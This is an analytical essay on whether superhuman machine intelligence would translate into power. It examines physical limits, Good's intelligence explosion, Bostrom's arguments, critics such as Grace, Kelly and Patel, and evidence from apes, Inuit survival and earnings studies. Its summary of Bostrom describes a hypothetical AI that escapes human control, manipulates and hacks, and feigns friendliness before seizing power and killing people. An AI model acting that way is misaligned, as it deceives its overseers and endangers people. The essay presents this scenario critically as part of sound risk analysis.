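The best reply is that real data contain more than two measurements. Blood samples taken over several years may show which change came first. Some people may carry a gene that keeps the protein low from birth, and if they fall ill as often as everyone else, the protein is probably not the cause. An able reasoner might notice this in old records, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. The answer would still depend on a natural intervention, because the gene lowers the protein much as an experimenter might.

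### The energy cost of computing

Physics also limits how much a machine can compute. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Li divides an agent's power supply by this amount to get the maximum number of bits it can erase per second. For 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, the limit is about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

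AI Impacts lists estimates of the brain's computation that range from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations per second. The highest is for simulating the random motion of individual molecules, which a computer would hardly need to do to think. Estimates based on the number of connections between neurons and how often the neurons fire range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷. The Landauer limit at 20 watts is 70,000 times the top of that narrower range. The comparison is rough, since one arithmetical operation may erase many bits, but even at a thousand bits per operation the limit would be 70 times the top of the range. A machine could also use more than 20 watts, and a data centre that draws a gigawatt has 50 million times as much power.

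This leaves a lot of room for more computation, but a machine's achievements would not necessarily grow in proportion. With 70,000 times as much computation, a plain chess search would reach about three moves further, counting each player's move separately.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies to the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who had listed physical limits among his reasons to doubt runaway growth in machine intelligence. Yampolskiy accepts that these limits exist but thinks they may be too far away to matter in practice, which seems right for energy. He also points out that returns can diminish forever without the total reaching a ceiling, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which eventually passes any number you choose. But the sum grows so slowly that it needs 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20, so a finite agent might never notice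 that there was no ceiling.

### Planning over years

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that superhuman skill gives less of an advantage over long horizons because events become harder to predict. A sophisticated forecaster easily beats a crude one over a few days, but both get worse as the horizon grows, until neither does better than a simple rule of thumb. Beyond that point, extra intelligence helps little. They expect AI to be far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive, because others can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, while a company's strategy may take ten years to evaluate.

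Barak and Edelman also argue that people facing a hostile AI with long-term plans would have AI systems of their own to write software, find security holes and check proposals. They therefore compare a firm that has a human chief executive and AI engineers with one run entirely by AI, and doubt that the firm run by AI would have an overwhelming advantage.

Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers comes from tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who became chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Future doctors had scored about 1.2 above, though the executives earned three times as much. If the ability these tests measure were the key to running a large organisation, Barak and Edelman would expect the leaders of such organisations to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

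This is only modest evidence. Medical schools select students by examination and company boards don't, so doctors' scores may reflect how they were admitted more than what the work demands. AI Impacts also notes that the figures would look the same if boards had to trade intelligence against something else, such as charisma. A machine might not face that trade-off. Even in a chaotic system, someone has to discover the good rules of thumb, which can be difficult.

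Barak and Edelman also give a technical reason. Developers train some systems by *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries actions and receives a reward for success. If each step carries a 5% chance of a fatal mistake, only 0.6% of attempts get through 100 steps to the reward, so the system has very few successes to learn from. Trainers can reduce this obstacle by rewarding progress along the way. Barak and Edelman had also made their argument by early 2023, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games, and developers have since used it much more widely.

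They present their claims as more likely true than false, and admit that they cannot rule out an AI executive with superhuman intuition. One reader objected that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that works, whereas their argument has to cover every possible strategy. AI Impacts thinks they have shown that the machine's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but not that it would be close to zero, since humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

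### Omniscience and outdoing people

Any one of the limits on search, prediction, causal knowledge and energy rules out a literally all-knowing machine, but not one that only has to outdo people, who are subject to the same limits and usually reach them first. A limit keeps machines from far surpassing people only where people are already close to it. No machine can beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses or predict the twentieth bounce of a pinball, but chess programs now play far better than Kasparov did.

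In a contest with people, the limits on search and energy matter least, because people are far from both and a machine could outperform us without getting near either. Chaos matters more. It makes some plans fail however clever the planner is, and it favours whoever can keep observing events and adjusting their plans. People currently have most of the access needed to do this. The limit on causal inference also matters, because a machine that needs an experiment to settle a question must either find one that somebody has already done or get control of a laboratory.

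How much these two limits would narrow a machine's lead depends on how much of the world's predictable structure people have yet to discover. No theorem gives that quantity. Scientists are still finding new regularities, many of them in old data, so much probably remains undiscovered.

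## Arguments that intelligence brings power, and objections to them

Even if machines became far better than people at thinking, they would not necessarily control anything. Good argued that machines would far surpass human intelligence. Bostrom argued, briefly in a 2009 essay and at length in his 2014 book, that such machines could transform the world or take it over. Most of their critics accept that machines could outdo us at many things, but dispute what would follow.

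### A machine that designs better machines

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, begins by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
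4. Those machines would design better ones still, so there would be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, as long as it is docile enough to tell us how to control it.

The third step would follow if one person had designed the first ultraintelligent machine, because a better designer could improve on that person's best work. But thousands of people work on AI systems, and Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time. A machine could be a better engineer than anyone alive and still not match the industry that built it. Many copies of the machine might match it, given enough computers to run them.

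The fourth step needs an assumption about how quickly improvement gets harder. In his 2014 book, Bostrom takes the effort that goes into improving a system and divides it by the system's *recalcitrance*, or resistance to improvement, to get the rate at which its intelligence grows. Suppose that a machine's effort equals its current intelligence *I*, which starts at 1, and that we measure time in years. The outcome then depends on the recalcitrance *R*:

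| Recalcitrance as the machine improves | Intelligence after ten years |
|---|---|
| Falls (*R* = 1/*I*) | Passes every finite level within one year |
| Stays the same (*R* = 1) | About 22,000 |
| Rises in proportion (*R* = *I*) | 11 |
| Rises with the square (*R* = *I*²) | About 4.6 |

The machine keeps improving itself in every row, as Good expected, but only the first two rows look like explosions. Yudkowsky treats this as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a mind gains by using its improvements to improve itself further. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) restates Bostrom's argument as numbered propositions in order to refute it, and includes his claim that the physical properties of computers make machine intelligence easier to improve than human intelligence. That is plausible, but we can't tell from a comparison with brains which row of the table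 we are in.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) argues against the third step. It scores idealised machines with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. A machine that designs another presumably knows the other's code and knows that everything the other asserts in mathematics is true. The designer can then work out everything its creation knows and a little more, so each new machine scores lower than its designer. A sequence of ordinals can't keep falling forever, so a chain of machines that each design the next has to end. The paper allows that machines might escape this limit by collaborating.

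The argument against Good's third step assumes that designers know their products are truthful. AI developers don't know this about the systems they train, and the best chess programs beat the people who wrote them. The argument therefore doesn't refute Good's third step for machines that build their successors by training and testing.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that nobody had observed an intelligence explosion by November 2025, some sixty years after Good described one. This is weak evidence against Good's argument, because the argument concerns what happens after a machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and nobody had built such a machine. It is stronger evidence against predictions that an explosion would happen by then.

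### The argument from human dominance

Good's four steps don't mention power. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a three-page essay that shares its title with his later book, brings it in through the success of our own species. "Intelligence is a big deal", he begins, and then argues roughly as follows:

1. Humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, not because of strong muscles or sharp teeth.
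2. Brains gave us complex societies, technology and science, and brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops.
3. Brain power is not a constant of nature. Machines can in principle process information more efficiently than brains, run much faster, and pass on everything they know to each new copy.
4. Someone may therefore build a machine that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant domain.
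5. Such a machine would quickly develop all sorts of technologies, and would be extremely good at planning, persuading and manipulating.

Bostrom thought human-level machines might be centuries away, but that the next step, to superintelligence, could take weeks or hours.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that greater intelligence always brings greater power. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, quotes Davis's review. Bostrom observes that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity made humans enormously powerful, and Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to us as we compare to a mouse, but Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a closer comparison.

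Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, accepts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that brains matter but denies that individual brains explain human success. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he has inherited the discoveries of everyone who lived between them, and because banks and the internet let him deal with millions of other people.

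This leaves Bostrom's first two premises mostly intact, since thinking did produce the discoveries. It undermines the inference from what human brains achieved together over thousands of years to what one better brain would achieve. However, Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating. If people became powerful by sharing what they learned, machines that can copy everything they learn have an advantage even if none of them is a genius.

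### Six superpowers

Bostrom's 2014 book lists six abilities that would matter to a machine trying to take control of the world. He calls them *cognitive superpowers*:

| Superpower | What it would secure |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Further gains in the machine's own intelligence |
| Strategising | Distant goals, even against opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escape from human control, support, and influence over what people do |
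| Hacking | Stolen computers, money and infrastructure, and another means of escape |
| Technology research | Military force, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Money to spend on taking over |

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The argument then goes like this:

1. Researchers build a "seed AI", which gets steadily better at improving itself until it does most of the work and brings about an intelligence explosion.
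2. It uses its skill at AI research to give itself whichever superpowers it lacks.
3. It can now outdo everyone else put together at planning, persuasion, hacking, research and making money.
4. It therefore has a decisive strategic advantage. It prepares in secret while appearing friendly, and then acts openly, perhaps by killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

The last step is hard to dispute, because Bostrom has defined the superpowers as abilities that nobody else can match. The second step is much easier to doubt. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* states the premise that a seed superintelligence has the "cognitive and physical means" to bring all the Earth's resources under its control. Skill at AI research might supply the cognitive means, but the physical means include factories and laboratories, which the machine would have to build, buy, steal or persuade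 people to lend.

Two commenters under *Superintelligence 8* disagreed about how much an AI could achieve with only one of the six superpowers. One feared that an AI good only at trading shares could acquire a large part of the world's wealth. The other replied that governments would sooner close the stock markets permanently, or require buyers to appear in person and sign on paper. A trading AI's profits depend on rules that people can change. An AI with all six superpowers might prevent such changes, but it would have to acquire the other five before anyone became alarmed.

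Bostrom also argues that an agent with present human abilities could take over much of the accessible universe if it were patient, careful about existential risks, united and free of opponents. If so, opposition and disunity hold us back more than a lack of intelligence does. A machine would also face opposition, at least at first.

### Mistakes that nobody can predict

None of these arguments requires a machine that is always right. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose relative efficiency as a more modest standard. It compares two agents, say Alice and Bob, within one domain, and it has two forms:

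- Alice is *epistemically efficient* relative to Bob if he can't predict any of the ways in which her predictions are mistaken.
- Alice is *instrumentally efficient* relative to Bob if he can't predict any of the ways in which she falls short in pursuing her goals.

Share prices illustrate the epistemic form. Your uncle buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he loves Super Mario, but the sellers also know about the game. If nobody in finance knew about it and the shares cost a dollar, the first hedge fund to find out would buy them and push up the price. The price may well be wrong, but your uncle can't tell whether it is too high or too low. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that some of their friends made money by predicting how the COVID lockdowns would affect the market, so even share prices are efficient only most of the time.

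The other example is the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. We couldn't predict that very advanced aliens would guess 10% too low because they had overlooked how light hydrogen is, since they could think of that too. If the aliens estimate *a* and the true number is *x*, our best guess at *x* − *a* is zero. If it were anything else, we could improve their estimate by adding our guess to it. For an omniscient being, *x* − *a* itself would always be zero.

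Relative efficiency is therefore a much weaker assumption than omniscience, and it is compatible with the limits that chaos and computation impose. A superintelligence might be unable to predict the twentieth bounce of a pinball and still be efficient relative to us, provided that we can't correct its guess. Efficiency also depends on who the agent is compared with. Carlsen is instrumentally efficient relative to most chess players, but not relative to the chess program Stockfish, which can find his mistakes.

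If a machine were efficient relative to us in every domain that mattered, we couldn't expect to beat it with a trick it had missed. But we might still beat it with more resources. A player who finds the best move in a hopeless position still loses, and our failure to see a better move than the machine's doesn't mean that a winning one exists.

The comparison with share prices may also overstate the machine's ability. Prices are hard to beat because traders make money by correcting them every day. A machine that planned to take over the world would have no record of corrected attempts to learn from, and it might make mistakes that people could foresee.

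### What the word "intelligence" means

Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that whether intelligence brings power depends on what intelligence means. The claim is true by definition if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and Stalin then counts as highly intelligent because he gained power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the claim could be false, and the most powerful people don't have the most of that skill. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates less with it than with height. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because their designers made them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning.

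He doesn't deny that intelligence matters to societies. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build an empire.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to Good's argument, because his premises and conclusion are both about thinking and design. The meaning changes only if a reader takes "left far behind" to mean "no longer in control".

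Bostrom's 2009 essay is more vulnerable. He defines "intelligence" broadly, to include abilities such as creativity, social intuition and wisdom, which makes his claim about human dominance plausible. But when he explains why machines could surpass us, he relies mostly on speed, memory, copying and better learning algorithms. These wouldn't obviously produce wisdom or social intuition, yet his machine ends up superb at persuasion. In the 2014 argument, the change comes when a machine that is good at AI research acquires superpowers such as economic productivity, which Bostrom measures against what the rest of civilisation can bring about.

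Bostrom could use the broad meaning of intelligence throughout. It would then be easier to argue that intelligence brings power, but he would have to show that someone can build a machine with good social judgement, and evidence of faster chips wouldn't be enough. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills Trump has. He doubts only that training AI systems on valuable tasks such as coding will produce them. So his objection leaves Bostrom's conclusion possible, but makes it depend more on the premise that a machine can surpass us in every significant domain.

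*Not all capabilities will be created equal* avoids the problem by replacing the term "superintelligence" with "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The new term names the ability that matters, but we still need evidence that anyone will build such an agent.

Some of Patel's readers replied that intelligence can matter a lot even if other traits do too. This is a good defence of the view that intelligence is one source of power, but the view that it is decisive requires much more.

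A commenter on the forum copy of Patel's essay made a stronger reply, arguing that people need leaders because one person has the technical knowledge and another has the social skill. An AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue the same goals. Such a group would need less of the authority that makes Trump powerful, because it wouldn't have to win over its own members. That answers much of what Patel says about individuals. But the commenter assumes that the copies would have goals of their own. The copies would also need a lot of computers, which would at first belong to somebody else.

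### More than one kind of intelligence

Kelly objects that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can go up. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, he lists five assumptions behind the fear of superhuman AI and answers them with five "heresies". If he is right, they affect the arguments in different ways:

| Assumption | Kelly's answer | What it would do to the arguments |
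|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, exponentially | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless | An intelligence explosion has no single scale to climb |
| AI will become general-purpose, like us | Humans don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either | No machine acquires all six superpowers |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit this | Very little, since a machine needn't think like a person |
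| Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of it is infinite | The explosion stops, perhaps far above us |
| Superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress | Better thinking brings results slowly |

For the first heresy, Kelly argues that nobody has a scientific way to rank animals such as a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could. He adds that two centuries of industry haven't produced one machine that beats an average person at every physical task. For the second, he argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything can't do each thing as well as a specialised one.

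Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single ranking of minds, though the animal examples show that such a ranking can be arbitrary. A mind that beats another in virtually every domain comes out ahead however we weight the domains. A machine may not even need to beat us that broadly to dominate us, since humans came to dominate squirrels without matching their memory for acorns.

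Kelly's claim about general-purpose minds has held up less well, because one language model can translate, write programs and answer questions about medicine. He admits that he could be wrong and puts the chance of some kind of AI singularity above zero.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take account of language models and define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals. They argue that there are so many possible goals and environments that any single score for intelligence is arbitrary. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with errors few humans would make. For example, someone can alter a picture too slightly for any person to notice, and an image classifier will mislabel it with high confidence.

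Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against taking such errors as proof that a system lacks intelligence. Optical illusions fool people too, and we don't conclude that people lack intelligence. But if people can find inputs that reliably confuse a machine, they can predict some of its mistakes, so it isn't efficient relative to them in that domain. An opponent could exploit the weakness until the machine found and fixed it.

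Hutter explains that the philosopher David Chalmers suggested a way to argue for an intelligence explosion without measuring intelligence on a single scale. Many cognitive abilities are correlated with intelligence, and if they all grow explosively, intelligence may too. This works if the abilities rise together in machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give reasons to expect uneven growth, in which case Good's argument would still hold for skill at machine design but not for everything else.

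### From intelligence to control

Even if a machine becomes better than any person at nearly everything, Grace sees several gaps between that and control over anything. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. She thinks people who expect a slightly superhuman machine to invent far better weapons on its own are confusing what one person can do with what a society can do. This counts against a sudden takeover by a few such machines, but not against a takeover by millions of them.

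People also have tools, which can narrow a machine's advantage over them. An AI agent that made pictures in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 with an image generator. Employers may prefer people with good tools to an agent whose aims they can't check, and the money an AI earns will probably go to its owners. These points make it less likely that machines would gradually gather power through ordinary work. They matter less if a machine is so much better than people with tools that employers accept the risk, or if it can steal what it needs.

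Grace's most general objection is that the case for AI risk assumes intelligence eventually outweighs every other advantage, and she knows of no reason to think so. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. In her example, Charlotte is more intelligent than David, but David starts with more control over the world.

Suppose Charlotte starts with 1% of David's resources, and hers grow by 20% a year while his grow by 5%. She overtakes him after about 35 years. But if David can use his wealth to hire clever advisers and grow by 20% as well, she never catches up. He might also notice what she is doing and take her resources. So greater intelligence makes up for fewer resources in the long run only if it produces a lasting difference in growth that the other side can't copy or stop.

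*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* distinguishes the power that people have in themselves from "keyholder" power, which works because others have arranged the world to respond to a particular person. For example, a billionaire can move money because a bank recognises her. Keyholder power tends to grow in proportion to what someone already has, which favours David. But intelligence helps people get access that nobody meant to give them, the way hackers do, and the paper suggests that this might be a short cut for Charlotte.

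According to the essay, a sufficiently superior intelligence could probably make very large jumps in this way, but the essay identifies no individual who has done so since people began to allocate resources by privilege. Early humans overtook other animals in a world without bank accounts or passwords, whereas a machine would start in a world full of them, and jumps may get harder as people secure more of their resources. Bostrom's argument from human dominance omits this difference, which favours the side already in control.

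## What comparisons among humans and with other animals show

Bostrom argues from human dominance, treating the gap between people and other apes as an example of what extra brainpower can do. Psychologists have studied what that gap consists of. Economists and sociologists have measured how closely ability correlates with success among people, which gives another rough guide to how much intelligence helps.

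### Toddlers and apes

Human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes. If a bigger brain simply improved every kind of thinking, a small child should beat an ape by about as much on one sort of test as on another. To check this, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. In the physical tasks, they had to do things like keep track of a hidden reward while the experimenter moved it. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution, follow someone's gaze or work out what someone was trying to do. They gave these shares of correct answers:

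| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Reading goals and attention | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but far better on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from each other, which children use to pick up the rest of their culture's knowledge. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the correlations between scores showed no general intelligence factor. They think this rules out the idea that people are just apes with more "cerebral horsepower".

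The averages overstate the contrast. The social learning score comes from only three trials, and without it the children's lead over the chimpanzees on social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The tie on causality depends on one trial in which participants had to fetch a reward with a stick. The chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and the children 23%. On the other three causality tasks, the chimpanzees averaged 63% and the children 80%. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the special human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

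Another problem is that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains were still growing. Human adults would easily beat chimpanzees at arithmetic, but we can't tell from a test at one age how much of that advantage comes from schooling and how much from a maturing brain. So the experiment is good evidence that small children are unusually good at learning from others, but weaker evidence that people have no general advantage.

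### Surviving in the Arctic

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that no individual is nearly clever enough to work out how to live in even one habitat. They ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. You would need clothes made from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewn with needles finer than the thread. You would need a stone lamp that burns seal fat, because there are no trees. To eat, you would have to find seals' breathing holes in the ice and wait beside one in the dark, sometimes for hours.

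Sir John Franklin's expedition became trapped near King William Island in 1846, with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Every member died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for almost a thousand years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there, starting in 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

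People can also lose knowledge without becoming less intelligent. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many older members of an isolated Inuit group in northwest Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fish spears but couldn't make them. They lived without these tools for about 40 years, and their numbers fell, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how to make them.

Both cases compare people of similar natural ability but different knowledge. They show that knowledge matters a great deal when intelligence stays the same, but not how a far more intelligent castaway would have done. Scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning had also impaired Franklin's men. But the Greenlanders failed to reinvent tools they had already seen, even though they had decades to do it. A machine that had read about kayaks might have the same trouble if nobody had written down the important details.

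Boyd and colleagues explain how a group can produce tools that none of its members understands. Suppose your uncle's bow shoots further than yours. You copy its thickness, its taper and the way he plaits the sinew, although only the plaiting makes a difference. Someone else combines your plaiting with a better shape from another village. After many generations the group makes excellent bows without anyone knowing why they work so well.

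Something similar happened in Greenland after 1824, when a hunter called Jens Reimer fixed a wooden plate to his kayak to keep it steady while he fired a gun. Younger hunters were so embarrassed by their crude copies that they hid them below the waterline, where the plates turned out to work better. Hunters then improved the design for another fifty years.

This adds to Grace's point that people became powerful by sharing discoveries, because it suggests that many of those discoveries came from trial and error. Better reasoning could rule out many bad bow designs in advance, but people would probably still have to test the rest by shooting with them.

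### Does culture depend on intelligence anyway?

The psychologist Steven Pinker and others give more credit to individual reasoning. They argue that people survive in so many habitats because they can work out causes and effects, invent tools to suit local conditions, and pass on what they learn. On this view, culture is something clever animals produce, and it lets many individuals benefit from the work that went into each discovery.

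Boyd and colleagues reply that copying doesn't help a population adapt if all it does is save people the effort of learning for themselves. Imitators do well at first and become more common, but as they increasingly copy one another, more of what they copy is out of date. They keep spreading until they do no better than people who learn for themselves, and the population ends up no better off than if nobody had imitated. Culture helps only if it also improves what people know, for example because they copy the most successful hunters or make small improvements to what they inherit.

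This is a good answer to the claim that sharing only makes invention easier. But people still need intelligence to judge who is successful and when to trust their own evidence. Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee in planning and causal reasoning. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) also describes our ape ancestor as already "highly intelligent".

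Culture and intelligence therefore seem to multiply each other's effects. Chimpanzees can watch each other, but they don't build up complicated technology. Franklin's sailors had human brains but lacked local knowledge, and they starved. The human record supports the claim that intelligence was necessary for dominating the planet, but we can't tell how much intelligence and culture each contributed, because no species has had one at our level without the other.

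### How wide is the human range?

To extrapolate from chimpanzees and people to machines, we would also need to know how far apart the two are in intelligence. Yudkowsky argues that the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial next to the one between a mouse and a chimpanzee. If so, an AI that reached the average human level might pass Einstein very soon afterwards. Scott Alexander of the blog Slate Star Codex found this convincing until he saw Grace's data on games. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best.

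One explanation is that the human range is much wider than Yudkowsky thinks. A Slate Star Codex post illustrates this with a hypothetical "zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Real measurements don't settle whether a scale like this is right. The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain with its body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if we subtract (5 against 2), but smaller if we divide (threefold against fivefold). Nobody knows which calculation is better, or whether either tracks intelligence closely.

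### Clever people and top earners

Among people, at least, there are tests that put everyone on the same scale. But even when ability and success are clearly related, the most successful people need not be the ablest. Suppose that ability and income have a correlation of 0.3 and that both follow a bell curve. We can then work out the expected ability of someone whose income is one in a million:

1. An income that only one person in a million exceeds is 4.75 standard deviations above average.
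2. With a correlation of 0.3, expected ability is 0.3 × 4.75, or about 1.4 standard deviations above average.
3. That is near the 92nd percentile.

In a country of ten million adults, this typical top earner would be less able than about 770,000 other people. Ability above the 92nd percentile still helps in this example, because each extra standard deviation of ability adds 0.3 standard deviations to expected income, however able someone already is. A person three standard deviations above average in ability has a 6.7% chance of being in the top 1% of earners, compared with 0.7% for a person of average ability. But because other things also affect income, and there are many more people of moderately high ability than geniuses, most top earners are not geniuses.

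Some evidence suggests that the real link is weaker at the top than this model implies. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used the scores of 59,000 Swedish men on a compulsory army test. Ability and wages were strongly related overall. But above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) reports a similar result for job prestige, with differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament found to be unrelated to their cognitive abilities.

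In the bell-curve example, average ability keeps rising with income, so a real plateau would mean that something else determines who earns the most. The researchers suspect luck and family background. The study covers only cognitive skills among men in Sweden, as the University of Amsterdam (2023) notes. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* instead finds that the relationship gets steeper near the top.

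Even if the plateau is real, it describes the ability of people who already earn a lot. To estimate the returns to intelligence, we would rather know how earnings change with ability. Earnings could keep rising with ability despite the plateau, because a few very able people could earn extremely high incomes while barely affecting the average ability of a large group of lucky high earners. A test designed to sort recruits may also be poor at distinguishing the very able from the merely able.

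Chief executives have power over other people as well as high pay. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, studied nearly all the male chief executives of Swedish companies, using measurements of their cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height at age 18. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on the three traits combined. Chief executives differed from other skilled professionals mostly in noncognitive ability. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient for becoming a chief executive.

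In an earlier version, Adams and colleagues (2014) found that these large-company executives were in the top 0.2% for pay, and that the traits explained less than a quarter of their pay premium. Even a fairly high correlation between pay and the traits would leave a gap between the executives' rankings on the two. If pay and the combined traits followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.57, people in the top 0.2% for pay would typically be in the top 5% for the traits. The top 5% of a million men is 50,000 men, far more than the number of large companies to run.

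### The ablest children

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth looked at people's later success after first identifying their ability. It has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able young people whom researchers identified between 1972 and 1997. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, gives some of the results in a review of research on human expertise:

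| | General population | Bottom quarter of the top 1% | Top quarter of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned a doctorate | About 1% | 20% | 32% |
| Got tenure at a top-50 US university | Not given | 0.4% | 3% |
| Earned a patent | 1% | 3.8% | 7.5% |

Among the top one in 10,000, 19% had earned patents. If scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom quarters of the top 1% are only about 0.7 standard deviations apart on average, yet the top quarter was twice as likely to have a patent and more than seven times as likely to have tenure at a leading university. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that ability stops mattering once someone is clever enough.

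Ability may not explain the whole difference. Abler children may also have had more ambitious families and better teachers, and universities select partly by tests. Doctorates and patents are also the kinds of success where we would most expect reasoning to matter. None of these figures measures control over other people. Among humans, greater ability seems to keep improving the odds of intellectual success, but its effect on wealth and authority at the very top is less clear.

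### Room above the experts

Gray Mirror's *The diminishing returns of intelligence* claims that the smartest people are already close to the point where more intelligence brings little further benefit. Its example is an AI that has to guess the length of the Emperor of China's nose, which nobody has seen because he always wears a mask. The AI could study portraits of his relatives, but his doctor could always get a more accurate answer by measuring the nose with calipers.

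The example shows that thought can't replace a missing measurement, as with the blood protein that might cause an illness. The essay also asserts, without support from the example or any other argument, that people have found most of the patterns in the data they already have. Weather forecasting counts against this. Forecasters once relied mostly on guesswork, but better theory let them find regularities that their predecessors had missed.

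In his revised manuscript, Sotala treats capability as the ability to learn from little data which actions will best further one's goals, and he examines it by asking what experts do. They build up *mental representations*, which let them recognise a situation and know what matters in it. For example, one firefighter felt that something was wrong at what seemed to be a kitchen fire and ordered his crew out just before the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement, which he didn't know existed. He at first credited extrasensory perception, but later interviews suggested that he had noticed the room was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire.

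People need practice and feedback to build such representations. Chess masters, test pilots and weather forecasters tend to become real experts because they soon find out whether they were right. Stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts tend not to. A machine might face the same difficulty in international politics, where situations rarely repeat and results may take years to appear. Sotala replies that a machine could get feedback from records, much as chess players try to guess a grandmaster's next move and then look it up. This should work for conversations, since there are billions online, but less well for events that have happened only a few times.

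His best evidence that people are not at the limit comes from a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether Russian forces would enter a particular city by a certain date. The organisers used Brier scores, which run from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that are certain and wrong. Always answering 50% scores 0.5. After a year, the best forecasters, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37, equivalent to always giving the true answer a probability of 65% and 57% respectively. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07, equivalent to 81%. They also predicted events 300 days away better than the others predicted events 100 days away.

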